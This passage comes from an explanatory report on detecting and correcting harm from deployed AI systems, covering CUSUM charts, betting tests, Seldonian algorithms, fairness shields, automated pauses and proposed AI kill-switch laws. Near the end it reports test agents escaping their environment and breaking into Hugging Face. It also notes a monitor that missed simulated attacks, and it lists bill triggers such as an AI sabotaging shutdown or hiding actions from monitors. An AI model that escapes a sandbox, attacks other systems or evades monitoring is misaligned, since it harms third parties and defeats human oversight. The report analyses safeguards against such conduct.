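| 3 | 26 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 27 | +2 | 6 |
| 7 | 24 | −1 | 5 |
| 8 | 30 | +5 | 10 |
| 9 | 28 | +3 | 13, alarm |

No single week went above 30, so the simple line would have missed the fault. Without the reset in step 3, a year of good weeks would build up a large negative total, which a new fault would have to offset before anyone noticed it. A large fault shows up immediately. The tool's update, which wrongly suspended 90 honest disabled claimants a week, would take the total from 0 to 65 in its first week.

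The limit h sets the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. These figures are approximate, and the delays assume that the total is at zero when the rate rises.

| Limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if the rate rises to 2.5% | Average delay if it rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 months | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 10 years | 11 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 15 | 90 years | 18 weeks | 4 weeks |

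Raising h from 5 to 10 seems worthwhile, since it nearly eliminates false alarms and delays detection of a rise to 3% by one week. The delay is longer for a rise to 2.5%. Even so, a fixed weekly threshold of 33, which gives a false alarm about once in eight years, would take about 20 weeks to detect that smaller rise, nearly twice as long as the CUSUM chart with h = 10.

All of these figures assume that the office knows the normal rate exactly and that random variation in one week doesn't affect the next. They also measure delay from when the office learns of each wrongful suspension. If it learns only through appeals that take five weeks, every delay is five weeks longer.

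### Intervals that are valid at every moment

An ordinary 95% confidence interval's guarantee applies only at one moment chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, however long the monitoring lasts. The office can therefore check the results every day and stop whenever it likes without invalidating the guarantee, although the intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

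Many of these methods come from an idea called testing by betting. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use it to monitor a fixed limit on a system's risk. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, case after case, that the harm rate is above the limit. The gambler's wealth after t cases is

M_t = (1 + λ(z_1 − ε)) × … × (1 + λ(z_t − ε))

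where ε is the limit, z is 1 if the case involved harm and 0 if it did not, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 5, each harmless case multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and each harmful one by 5.9. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 5.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to get richer. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. An office that raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

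At the updated tool's rate of 9%, the wealth would typically reach £20 after about 50 claims, well within the first week. But the same bet would lose money if the rate rose only to 3%, because it is too big for such a small advantage. With λ = 0.5, the gambler would detect that rise after about 1,350 claims. Practical methods therefore adjust λ as they go, using only past cases.

Timans and colleagues run one such gambler for every decision threshold the system might use, and rule out each threshold whose gambler gets rich. If they rule out every threshold, the operator has to change the model. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't hold for an operator that keeps switching between them.

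### The rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas

A fixed limit such as 2% is itself often an estimate, based on a limited number of past cases. The alarm rule that Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed allows for uncertainty on both sides. It uses a loss, which is a number scoring how bad the result was in each case:

1. From the original data, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the average loss.
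2. As new cases arrive, keep updating a lower bound L_t on the average loss since deployment, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the tolerance, the increase that the operator has decided to accept.

If the first bound fails with probability at most δ_S and the second with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds however the data change, whether the population shifts suddenly, drifts slowly or does both.

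The guarantee holds only if the loss has a fixed minimum and maximum and the operator learns the true outcome, even if late, for at least some cases. Cases must also be independent of one another, which is doubtful for the benefits office because one faulty data feed can cause hundreds of wrongful suspensions on the same day.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mostly used prediction errors as the loss, but an operator could use harm instead. The loss could be 1 if the tool wrongly suspended an honest claimant and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the harm rate. It could also reflect severity, such as 0.1 for a payment a few days late and 1 for the loss of a home. Losses of money need a cap, because one unlimited loss could outweigh everything else. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies a related test to toxicity, which is close to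 harm. The test checks whether the toxicity of a language model's output has changed by more than a set tolerance, and it can detect changes with hundreds of prompts.

Suppose the office has records of 10,000 honest disabled claimants from before the update, 200 of whom were wrongly suspended. The estimated rate of wrongful suspension is 2.0%, with an upper bound of about 2.3%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the office raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate passes 3.3%. After one week of the updated tool, the estimate is 9% and the lower bound is around 6%, so the office raises the alarm immediately. If the rate had risen only to 4%, the alarm would have taken roughly three months.

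The rule detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, a distinction many older methods did not try to make. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Moving the digits sideways was the only distortion that consistently caused serious errors, and it set off the alarm, even though it looks like the mildest one to a person.

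The main weakness for monitoring harm is that L_t concerns the average since deployment. If the tool ran for 100 weeks at 2% and the rate then jumped to 9%, the average would take another 17 weeks to pass 3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, which is only 20 months for δ = 5% and monthly checks.

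False alarms may be rarer than the 20-month guarantee implies. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses restarted tests with that guarantee to monitor a model that predicts which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When Xu simulated 144 months in which the relation between the model's scores and repayment never changed, only 6% to 7% of the runs raised an alarm.

### Working with few confirmed outcomes, or none

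True outcomes are often scarce. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the rule for operators who have none after deployment:

1. Using old cases with known outcomes, train a second model to estimate how large the first model's error is on each case.
2. Using other old cases, choose a cut-off for the estimates that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping wrong flags below a fifth of all flags.
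3. After deployment, run the second model on every new case and track the share it flags.
4. Raise an alarm when that share, after allowing for wrong flags and chance, has clearly risen.

The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. The researchers created more than 7,000 shifts in four datasets, including house prices and health surveys. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false.

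A harder test used US Census data. The researchers trained a model in each state on 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. Their method found 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version found only 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from this method is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method missed about half of the harmful shifts.

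The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the assumption that cases the second model flags wrongly do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this was true only about half the time. The increase was often less than one percentage point, which they consider small. But if an office's normal harm rate is 2%, an error of one point is half that rate.

A more basic limit is that the second model uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If a new law made a common kind of claim legitimate and the tool kept suspending such claims, they would look the same as before and the flagged share would not change. A method that uses no confirmed outcomes therefore can't replace checking some real cases.

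*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an AI model labels many cases, people label a few, and the human labels are used to correct the AI labeller's average error. The false-alarm guarantee then holds even if the AI labels badly. In one experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder at step 200, with one human label and 15 AI labels at each step. The language model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, using only the human labels, did so at around step 530. With a stronger AI labeller, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 450.

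That is a real but modest gain, and a delay of 170 steps is still long. The experiments also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept. The main benefit seems to be that the operator can use cheap labels without assuming they are accurate.

### A simulated hospital

Operators also must choose what to chart. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the options using a simulated model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment within five days or sends the patient home without one. The prediction therefore affects the treatment, which biases a naive comparison of predictions with outcomes.

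They considered three criteria:

1. The model's average predictive values stay above set levels. These are the positive predictive value and its counterpart, the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who indeed do not return.
2. The predictive values stay above set levels in each of several subgroups chosen in advance.
3. The predicted risks are not overconfident in any subgroup. A prediction of 90% is overconfident if the true risk is 75%.

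The researchers tested each criterion on observational and interventional data. In the observational data, clinicians chose the treatment and closely followed the model's recommendations. In the interventional data, treatments were assigned at random, but with a higher probability for the one the model recommended.

For the first two criteria, the researchers corrected the bias by weighting patients. A patient who had a 20% chance of getting their treatment counts five times, to represent similar patients who got the other treatment. The third criterion doesn't need these weights. With observational data, all three criteria rely on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

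The researchers tested six procedures, each a version of the CUSUM chart, plus a naive chart that ignored the bias. Each corrected procedure tolerated a drop of two percentage points and could have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 cases. The model suddenly got worse at case 500. The 12 scenarios varied whether the change affected patients with follow-up or those without, whether it moved their risks by 10 or 20 points, and whether it affected everyone, a subgroup that the charts tracked (40% of patients), or a subgroup that they did not (35%).

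The naive chart was the fastest when the change affected everyone but among the slowest in other scenarios. Its speed in the first case was partly misleading, because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the hospital started using the model, before anything went wrong.

Among the corrected procedures, checking for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Which of the other two criteria ranked second depended on whether the change was widespread or confined to a known subgroup. Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, whom clinicians in the observational data saw less often, and slowed it when the change affected patients without it. Randomizing made little difference to the overconfidence check, so a hospital using that check can avoid randomizing anyone.

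The simulation probably favours the overconfidence check, which performed best. The researchers made the model worse by moving true risks towards 50%, so that high predictions became too high and low ones too low, which is exactly the fault this check is designed to detect. A different fault might have produced a different ranking. However, they set the alarm limits in a way that made the other two criteria more sensitive than usual, and the overconfidence check still performed best. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since the model may have been slightly overconfident in some small subgroup from the start.

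There is better evidence that averages hide local problems, which Li also found with AI judges. When answers got slightly worse in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics didn't detect the change at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did. But each additional group tracked adds another chance of a false alarm, so the operator has to raise every limit to compensate.

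### Finding out what changed

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. Li is mainly concerned that the judge may have changed rather than the system, because companies update the models they sell access to without announcing it. Li proposes having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. A change in the monitored system can't affect these scores, so if they move, the judge has changed. When a different version of a Gemini model replaced the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. An operator that counts harm with an AI classifier could easily use the same check. Without it, a rise in the harm rate may only mean that the classifier has become stricter.

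Xu separates two other causes, a change in how many mortgages are repaid early and a decline in the model's ability to rank borrowers. When interest rates fall, many more people repay early, and the model's predictions are too low even if it ranks borrowers equally well. Xu's method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether they are the loans the model rated most likely to be repaid early. A separate chart tracks the number of early repayments. On data from 1.3 million American loans, an unchanging relation between scores and outcomes could reproduce 78% of the monthly variation in a regularly retrained model's AUC between 2004 and 2015, and 70% in later years. The margins of error are wide, but much of the movement in AUC may occur without any change in that relation.

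The amount of harm matters whatever its cause, because people are hurt either way. Xu's distinction helps in choosing the repair. If only the overall level has changed, recalibration may be enough.

### Rare harms

Every method so far relies on counting events. If a harm normally occurs once in 100,000 cases and the system handles 10,000 cases a week, the operator expects one event every ten weeks. If the rate doubles, the operator expects one every five weeks, and it takes a long time to tell the two rates apart.

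After 90 weeks, the operator would expect 9 events at the normal rate and 18 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 15 or more events would have a 4% chance of being triggered falsely and about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The operator therefore needs about 90 weeks for a reasonable chance of noticing the fault, which by then has harmed about nine extra people. Better statistics help little, since even a betting test tuned to detect exactly a doubling would need about a year and a half on average.

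The same calculation works for other rates, because detecting a doubling always takes about nine expected events.

| Normal rate | Cases needed to detect a doubling | Time at 10,000 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 9 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900,000 | 90 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 17 years |

Large increases are much easier to find. If the one-in-100,000 harm became ten times as common, the operator would have an 80% chance of seeing at least two events within three weeks, compared with 4% if the rate had not changed. Operators can also find increases sooner by pooling their data. Ten hospitals using the same software could detect a doubling in 9 weeks instead of 90, if they all recorded the harm the same way.

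Seeing no events does not rule out a raised rate. If an operator sees none in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. It holds because a rate of p gives a (1 − p)^n chance of no events, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a week with no events in 10,000 cases, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 30 times the normal rate. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) for the general point that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

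Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without a single event. Even a system with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of achieving that.

Safety tests before release are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that they are too small by three orders of magnitude for rare kinds of harm. It also calculates that, for a harm rate of 1% and 520 test prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure by a factor of 1.4. For rare enough harms, the single failure is stronger evidence.

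An operator could switch to a safer fallback unless the data show that harm is below the limit. This suits harms too serious to risk. But *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), a paper on monitoring with few labels, points out that such a rule can activate the fallback even when the system is safe, because the operator has too little data. For a one-in-a-million harm, the rule would nearly always activate the fallback for this reason.

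Some harms are so rare that nobody has thought to count them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets out to put an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The classic estimate of that chance is the number of kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs they have checked. If 12 kinds have appeared once each in 10,000 outputs, the chance is about 0.12%. At 10,000 cases a week, about 12 outputs in the first week would be expected to contain a new kind of failure.

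### Rates or single events

An operator can govern a harm by its rate only if it expects enough events within the longest delay it will accept. To detect a doubling of the rate, it needs about nine. The last two frequencies in this table are invented.

| Harm from the benefits tool | Expected at the normal rate | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disabled claimant wrongly suspended | 20 a week | The rate, checked weekly |
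| Wrongful suspension lasting over two months | 1 a week | The rate, checked over two or three months |
| Claimant loses their home because of a wrongful suspension | 1 in three years | Every single case |

A single event can justify action. One case is weak evidence about a rate, but investigators can read the file and find out what happened. If a claimant lost their home because the software discarded letters sent in large print, the office knows that it will happen again. Where the grave harm has a more common precursor, such as very long suspensions, the office can also monitor the precursor's rate and may get a warning before anyone loses their home.

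Single events produce false alarms too. The original tool wrongly suspends about 10,400 honest claimants a year. If one in a hundred claimants dies each year for unrelated reasons, about nine of them will die of those causes within a month of being suspended. A rule that switched the tool off after any death within a month of a suspension would soon switch it off needlessly. But the office can investigate nine deaths a year and keep the stronger response for deaths that the suspension helped to cause.

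Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, build up without any grave case. The operator can track these only as a rate, and has to measure it in enough people to detect a small change.

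## What an automated correction can do

An automated correction changes the system after an alarm without a person approving the change first. It can affect anything from a single output to the whole system. The table lists corrections from narrowest to widest, with rough speeds.

| Correction | What sets it off | Speed | Can the operator undo it? | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
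| Block or change one output | The score of that case | Under a second | Yes, though a late payment stays late | Earlier bad outputs, and those the filter misses |
| Send the case to a person or another model | An uncertain score, or a sensitive kind of case | Seconds for a model, hours or days for a person | Yes | Earlier errors, and the wait |
| Move the decision threshold | A harm rate above its limit | Minutes | Yes | Cases decided under the old threshold |
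| Restrict a use or a group of users | High harm in one subgroup or feature | Minutes to hours | Yes | Earlier harm, and harm outside the restriction |
| Roll back | A rise in harm after an update | Minutes to a day | Yes | Harm from the update, and the old version's own faults |
| Suspend | A grave case, or a rate at the stop level | Minutes, if a fallback is ready | Yes, but work piles up | Earlier harm, and the needs of people who relied on the system |
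| Retrain | Lasting drift | Days to months | Only if the operator kept the old model and data | Earlier harm, and harm during the wait |

Blocking an output or sending a case for review can protect the person whose case triggers it. Wider corrections, such as a rollback, usually respond to a harm rate or a grave case, so somebody has already been hurt by the time they start. If the benefits office ran its updated tool for three weeks before rolling back, the tool would have suspended 450 honest claimants, 270 of them disabled, and the rollback would not pay any of them.

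The updated tool suspends 360 claims a week. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each file before any payment stopped, the office would need about five full-time staff for the reviews. A second model could check the files in seconds, but one trained on the same records may repeat the first model's mistakes.

Software can change a decision threshold in minutes, but the office may not know for weeks whether the change helped. Suppose the office learns of wrongful suspensions through appeals that take five weeks, and a program raises the threshold a little each week that the harm rate is over its limit. The program will have raised the threshold about five times before the effect of the first increase shows up, and will probably let through more fraud than necessary.

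The narrowest remedy for the update's actual fault is to stop using the tool on disabled claimants and have staff decide those cases. This again requires the office to know who is disabled. Some commercial products for controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, also let operators choose how much to shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

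A rollback helps only if the old version is still fit for use. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but that version had been out of service for only a few days. If the data have drifted for a year, an old version could do more harm than the new one.

When an AI system is suspended, something else has to take over its work. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in the same article that a model's sudden absence could disrupt a business overnight. An operator may therefore hesitate to suspend a system if it has never rehearsed doing so.

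Retraining is slow and can make things worse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, review research on generative models that learn from their own outputs. They write the training data at round t as a mixture:

D_t = (1 − λ_t) × D_0 + λ_t × p_t

Here D_0 is the human data, p_t is what the current model produces, and λ_t is the share of model-made data. When λ_t is large, common patterns dominate and rare ones disappear. Suppose a kind of question makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, and the next model trains only on 1,000 of those outputs. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such question, in which case no later model in the chain can learn about it. Xie and Hu suggest watching for falling variety and worse results on rare cases, and rolling back when these signs appear. They also say that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible.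 That may be true of the collapsed model, but an operator that kept an older version and the human data can restart from those.

### Seldonian algorithms

These corrections all act on a system already in use. An operator can also build the harm limit into training, so that training only produces versions shown to meet it. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed a family of algorithms that do this, which they called Seldonian. *Science* published the work in 2019.

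The designer has to make sure that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and g is a measure of harm that is above zero when the model breaks the limit. The number δ is the highest acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks it. Returning no model counts as meeting the limit. For the benefits tool, g could be the wrongful suspension rate of honest disabled claimants minus 3%, with δ set at 5%. A typical algorithm then works like this:

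1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that catches as much fraud as possible and looks likely to meet the limit.
3. Use the second part, which the search never touched, to calculate an upper confidence bound on g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Several statistical tests can supply the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tests Thomas and colleagues use, works for any harm score between 0 and 1. With n held-out cases, it adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the observed rate. An exact binomial bound works only when each case is either harmful or not. The table applies both bounds to invented results.

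| Held-out honest disabled claimants | Wrongly suspended | Hoeffding bound | Binomial bound | Result with a 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) | 4.7% | 2.6% | Fails with Hoeffding, passes with binomial |
| 20,000 | 400 (2.0%) | 2.9% | 2.2% | Passes with both |
| 2,000 | 180 (9.0%) | 11.7% | 10.1% | Fails with both |

The first row shows how much the choice of test matters. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would reject a good version unless the office had about 15,000 held-out cases, because the inequality allows for harm scores that vary far more than rare yes-or-no events do. "No Solution Found" may therefore mean only that the office has too little data or is using a test that needs more data than necessary.

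Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 students, using it to predict university grades from scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two sexes within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of roughly 95%.

Their other experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The limit was that a new dosing policy must not increase dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often chose policies that increased it, even though its score penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which illustrates the advantage of limits over weighted scores. It found safe improvements with three to six months of data, and kept the existing policy when it had too little. When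 the *Science* paper came out, the group was not ready to test the algorithm on people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*.

Keeping the existing version is a sensible fallback only if that version is safe. If the benefits office retrains its tool because the current version wrongly suspends 9% of honest disabled claimants, a result of "No Solution Found" leaves that error rate unchanged. The office would need a separate rule for taking the tool out of use. It also can't keep testing candidates until one passes, because a bad version would eventually pass by chance, just as repeated weekly tests eventually raise a false alarm.

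A basic Seldonian guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the training data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lists several extensions that relax this assumption or widen the guarantee's use. A 2019 extension handles systems that get feedback only on the actions they choose. One from 2020 forecasts how conditions will change, and one from 2022 keeps its guarantee when the mix of people changes between training and deployment.

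The same paper contrasts Seldonian guarantees with conformal ones, which limit the average loss. Suppose the limit is again 3%, and a procedure produces a version with 1% harm nine times out of ten and one with 21% harm the tenth time. The procedure would meet a conformal guarantee because the average harm is 3%. It would fail a Seldonian guarantee with δ at 5% because it breaks the limit 10% of the time. But the Seldonian guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining 5% of versions can be, so an operator worried about disasters needs more than either guarantee.

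*Conformal Policy Control* also objects that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else trained. This matters because many operators buy their models. They could still run the held-out test on a purchased model and reject it if it fails, but they couldn't search for a better candidate.

### Fairness shields

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate program, called a shield, that monitors another system's decisions one by one and changes some of them to keep the gap between two groups within a limit. Each change carries a numerical penalty, and the shield is designed to keep the total penalty as low as possible. It doesn't require information about how the other system works, so it can be added to a purchased model.

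Suppose a bank's model decides 20 loan applications, ten from each of two groups, and the approval rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points. After 18 decisions, the model has approved 6 of 9 applicants from group A and 4 of 9 from group B. If it then approves the last applicant from group A and the shield allows this, group A ends at 70%. The last applicant from group B must then also get a loan, because a rejection would leave group B at 40%, which is 30 points lower.

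The shield compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of waiting. If there is a 50% chance that the model will reject the last applicant, from group B, and reversing that rejection would cost 1, then waiting has an expected cost of 0.5. If the model approved the current applicant, from group A, with high confidence, reversing that approval would cost 1, so the shield waits. If the approval was borderline and reversing it would cost only 0.3, the shield rejects the applicant now.

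For longer sequences, the shield works backwards from the final decision. Let V be the lowest expected cost of all future changes. At the end, V is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that, the shield leaves a decision alone when

V(after leaving it) ≤ cost of changing it + V(after changing it)

A poor forecast of future applicants makes the changes more expensive but doesn't by itself break the limit.

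Cano and colleagues present four algorithms. One guarantees fairness after a fixed number of decisions, and the other three aim to guarantee it at regular intervals. In their experiments, the shields kept the gap within the limit with reasonable tradeoffs.

However, a shield can limit the gap between groups without limiting harm. In the borderline case, it withdraws a loan approval from someone in group A without helping anyone in group B. A bank could discourage this by setting the shield to penalize withdrawing an approval more heavily than granting one. A shield can also use only the information available when it acts. It could even out how often the benefits tool suspends disabled and other claimants, but not how often it suspends honest claimants in each group, because the office doesn't yet know who is honest.

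### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

The maker of an AI medical device normally needs new authorization from the FDA before making a significant change to it, which slows repairs as well as improvements. In 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future updates when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again.

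In guidance it finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan for developing, testing and releasing changes includes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model and judge whether the result is good enough, and an update that fails its tests isn't released.

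The guidance allows updates that software installs automatically as well as those that people install, and it allows updates to differ between hospitals. Suppose a plan lets a chest X-ray tool retrain every three months on scans from the hospital that uses it. Each new version must detect at least 99% of abnormal X-rays in a held-out set, and its detection rate can't fall by more than two percentage points in any subgroup. If a version passes, the software could install it that night without the FDA reviewing it. But the tool couldn't start reading CT scans, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

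The tests in such a plan serve the same purpose as the held-out check in a Seldonian algorithm, and a regulator agrees to the limits beforehand. But a plan that tests only accuracy could still allow a harmful update. The plan mainly helps with retraining, since a maker can stop a dangerous device without an approved plan.

### Pauses that start unless someone objects

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 2 September, OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). It said it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

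For now, automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The rule matters most when the staff are unsure. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are real, and within 30 minutes the staff recognize 70 of the 90 false alarms and confirm 4 of the real problems. They can't decide about the other 26 alerts, so they pause the activity in all 26 cases, 6 of which are real problems.

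| Rule | Real problems stopped, of 10 | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if staff confirm the problem | 4 | 0 |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless staff find a false alarm | 10 | 20 |
| Pause at once, and resume if staff find a false alarm | 10 | 90, most of them short |

Compared with waiting for confirmation, OpenAI's rule stops 6 more real problems but causes 20 more needless pauses. It is the better rule if letting a real problem continue is more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless pause, which seems likely for an agent that may be attacking another company. For the most severe alerts, pausing at once may be better still, since an agent can do a lot in half an hour.

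The procedure also relies on people to pause the agent, so the agent could keep running if nobody answered a page. Software that stopped the agent when the time ran out would fix this. The pause would then be an automated correction, because people would have to approve continuing rather than stopping.

An automated pause can only begin after an alert. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and outsiders can't check it. The company did not give Congress the logs, and *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, calls both OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers insufficient. Anthropic has published a less flattering test of its own monitoring. Axios reports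 that the monitor had ten attempts to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It failed every time on half of them and succeeded every time on only 8.

### Shutdown laws

A government may want the power to force a company to stop its AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graded measures: slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending it, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

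The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its makers or operators did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
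- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill is a rare example of a proposed law with a numerical harm threshold. The threshold of 10 deaths is high, but the other triggers don't require anyone to be hurt, so the department could act on a near miss. The bill is poorly suited to slow harm because it refers to "an occurrence", and it is unclear whether ten deaths in separate conversations with a chatbot over a year would count as a single occurrence.

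As under OpenAI's rule, the system must stay off during a dispute. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, and the request is denied if the department doesn't reply within five days. The company can also go to court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which for a company at the $500 million minimum would equal a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The company would have to notify users and preserve its records, but the bill doesn't require it to repair any harm.

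The bill probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Other bills give the decision to different people. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act.

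| Bill | Who decides to stop a system | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | One of the listed incidents | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from a company's actions | Introduced in the House in July; a sponsor outlined changes in November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | The company's judgement | Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |

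A House bill with the same name as Kennedy's followed on 24 September. None of these bills has become law. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord he and the heads of the main AI companies signed in September is voluntary.

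Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could force doctors to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill largely avoids this by covering only the biggest systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a mandate would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet but not exceed. That could happen, but companies can already stop at any level of safety they like, so a legal minimum would reduce safety only if it weakened their existing reasons to do better.

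A more serious difficulty is that an order to a company doesn't affect copies of a model that other people run on their own machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Copies would stop when the licence ended, wherever they were, but countries would have to agree to build this into all the most advanced chips.

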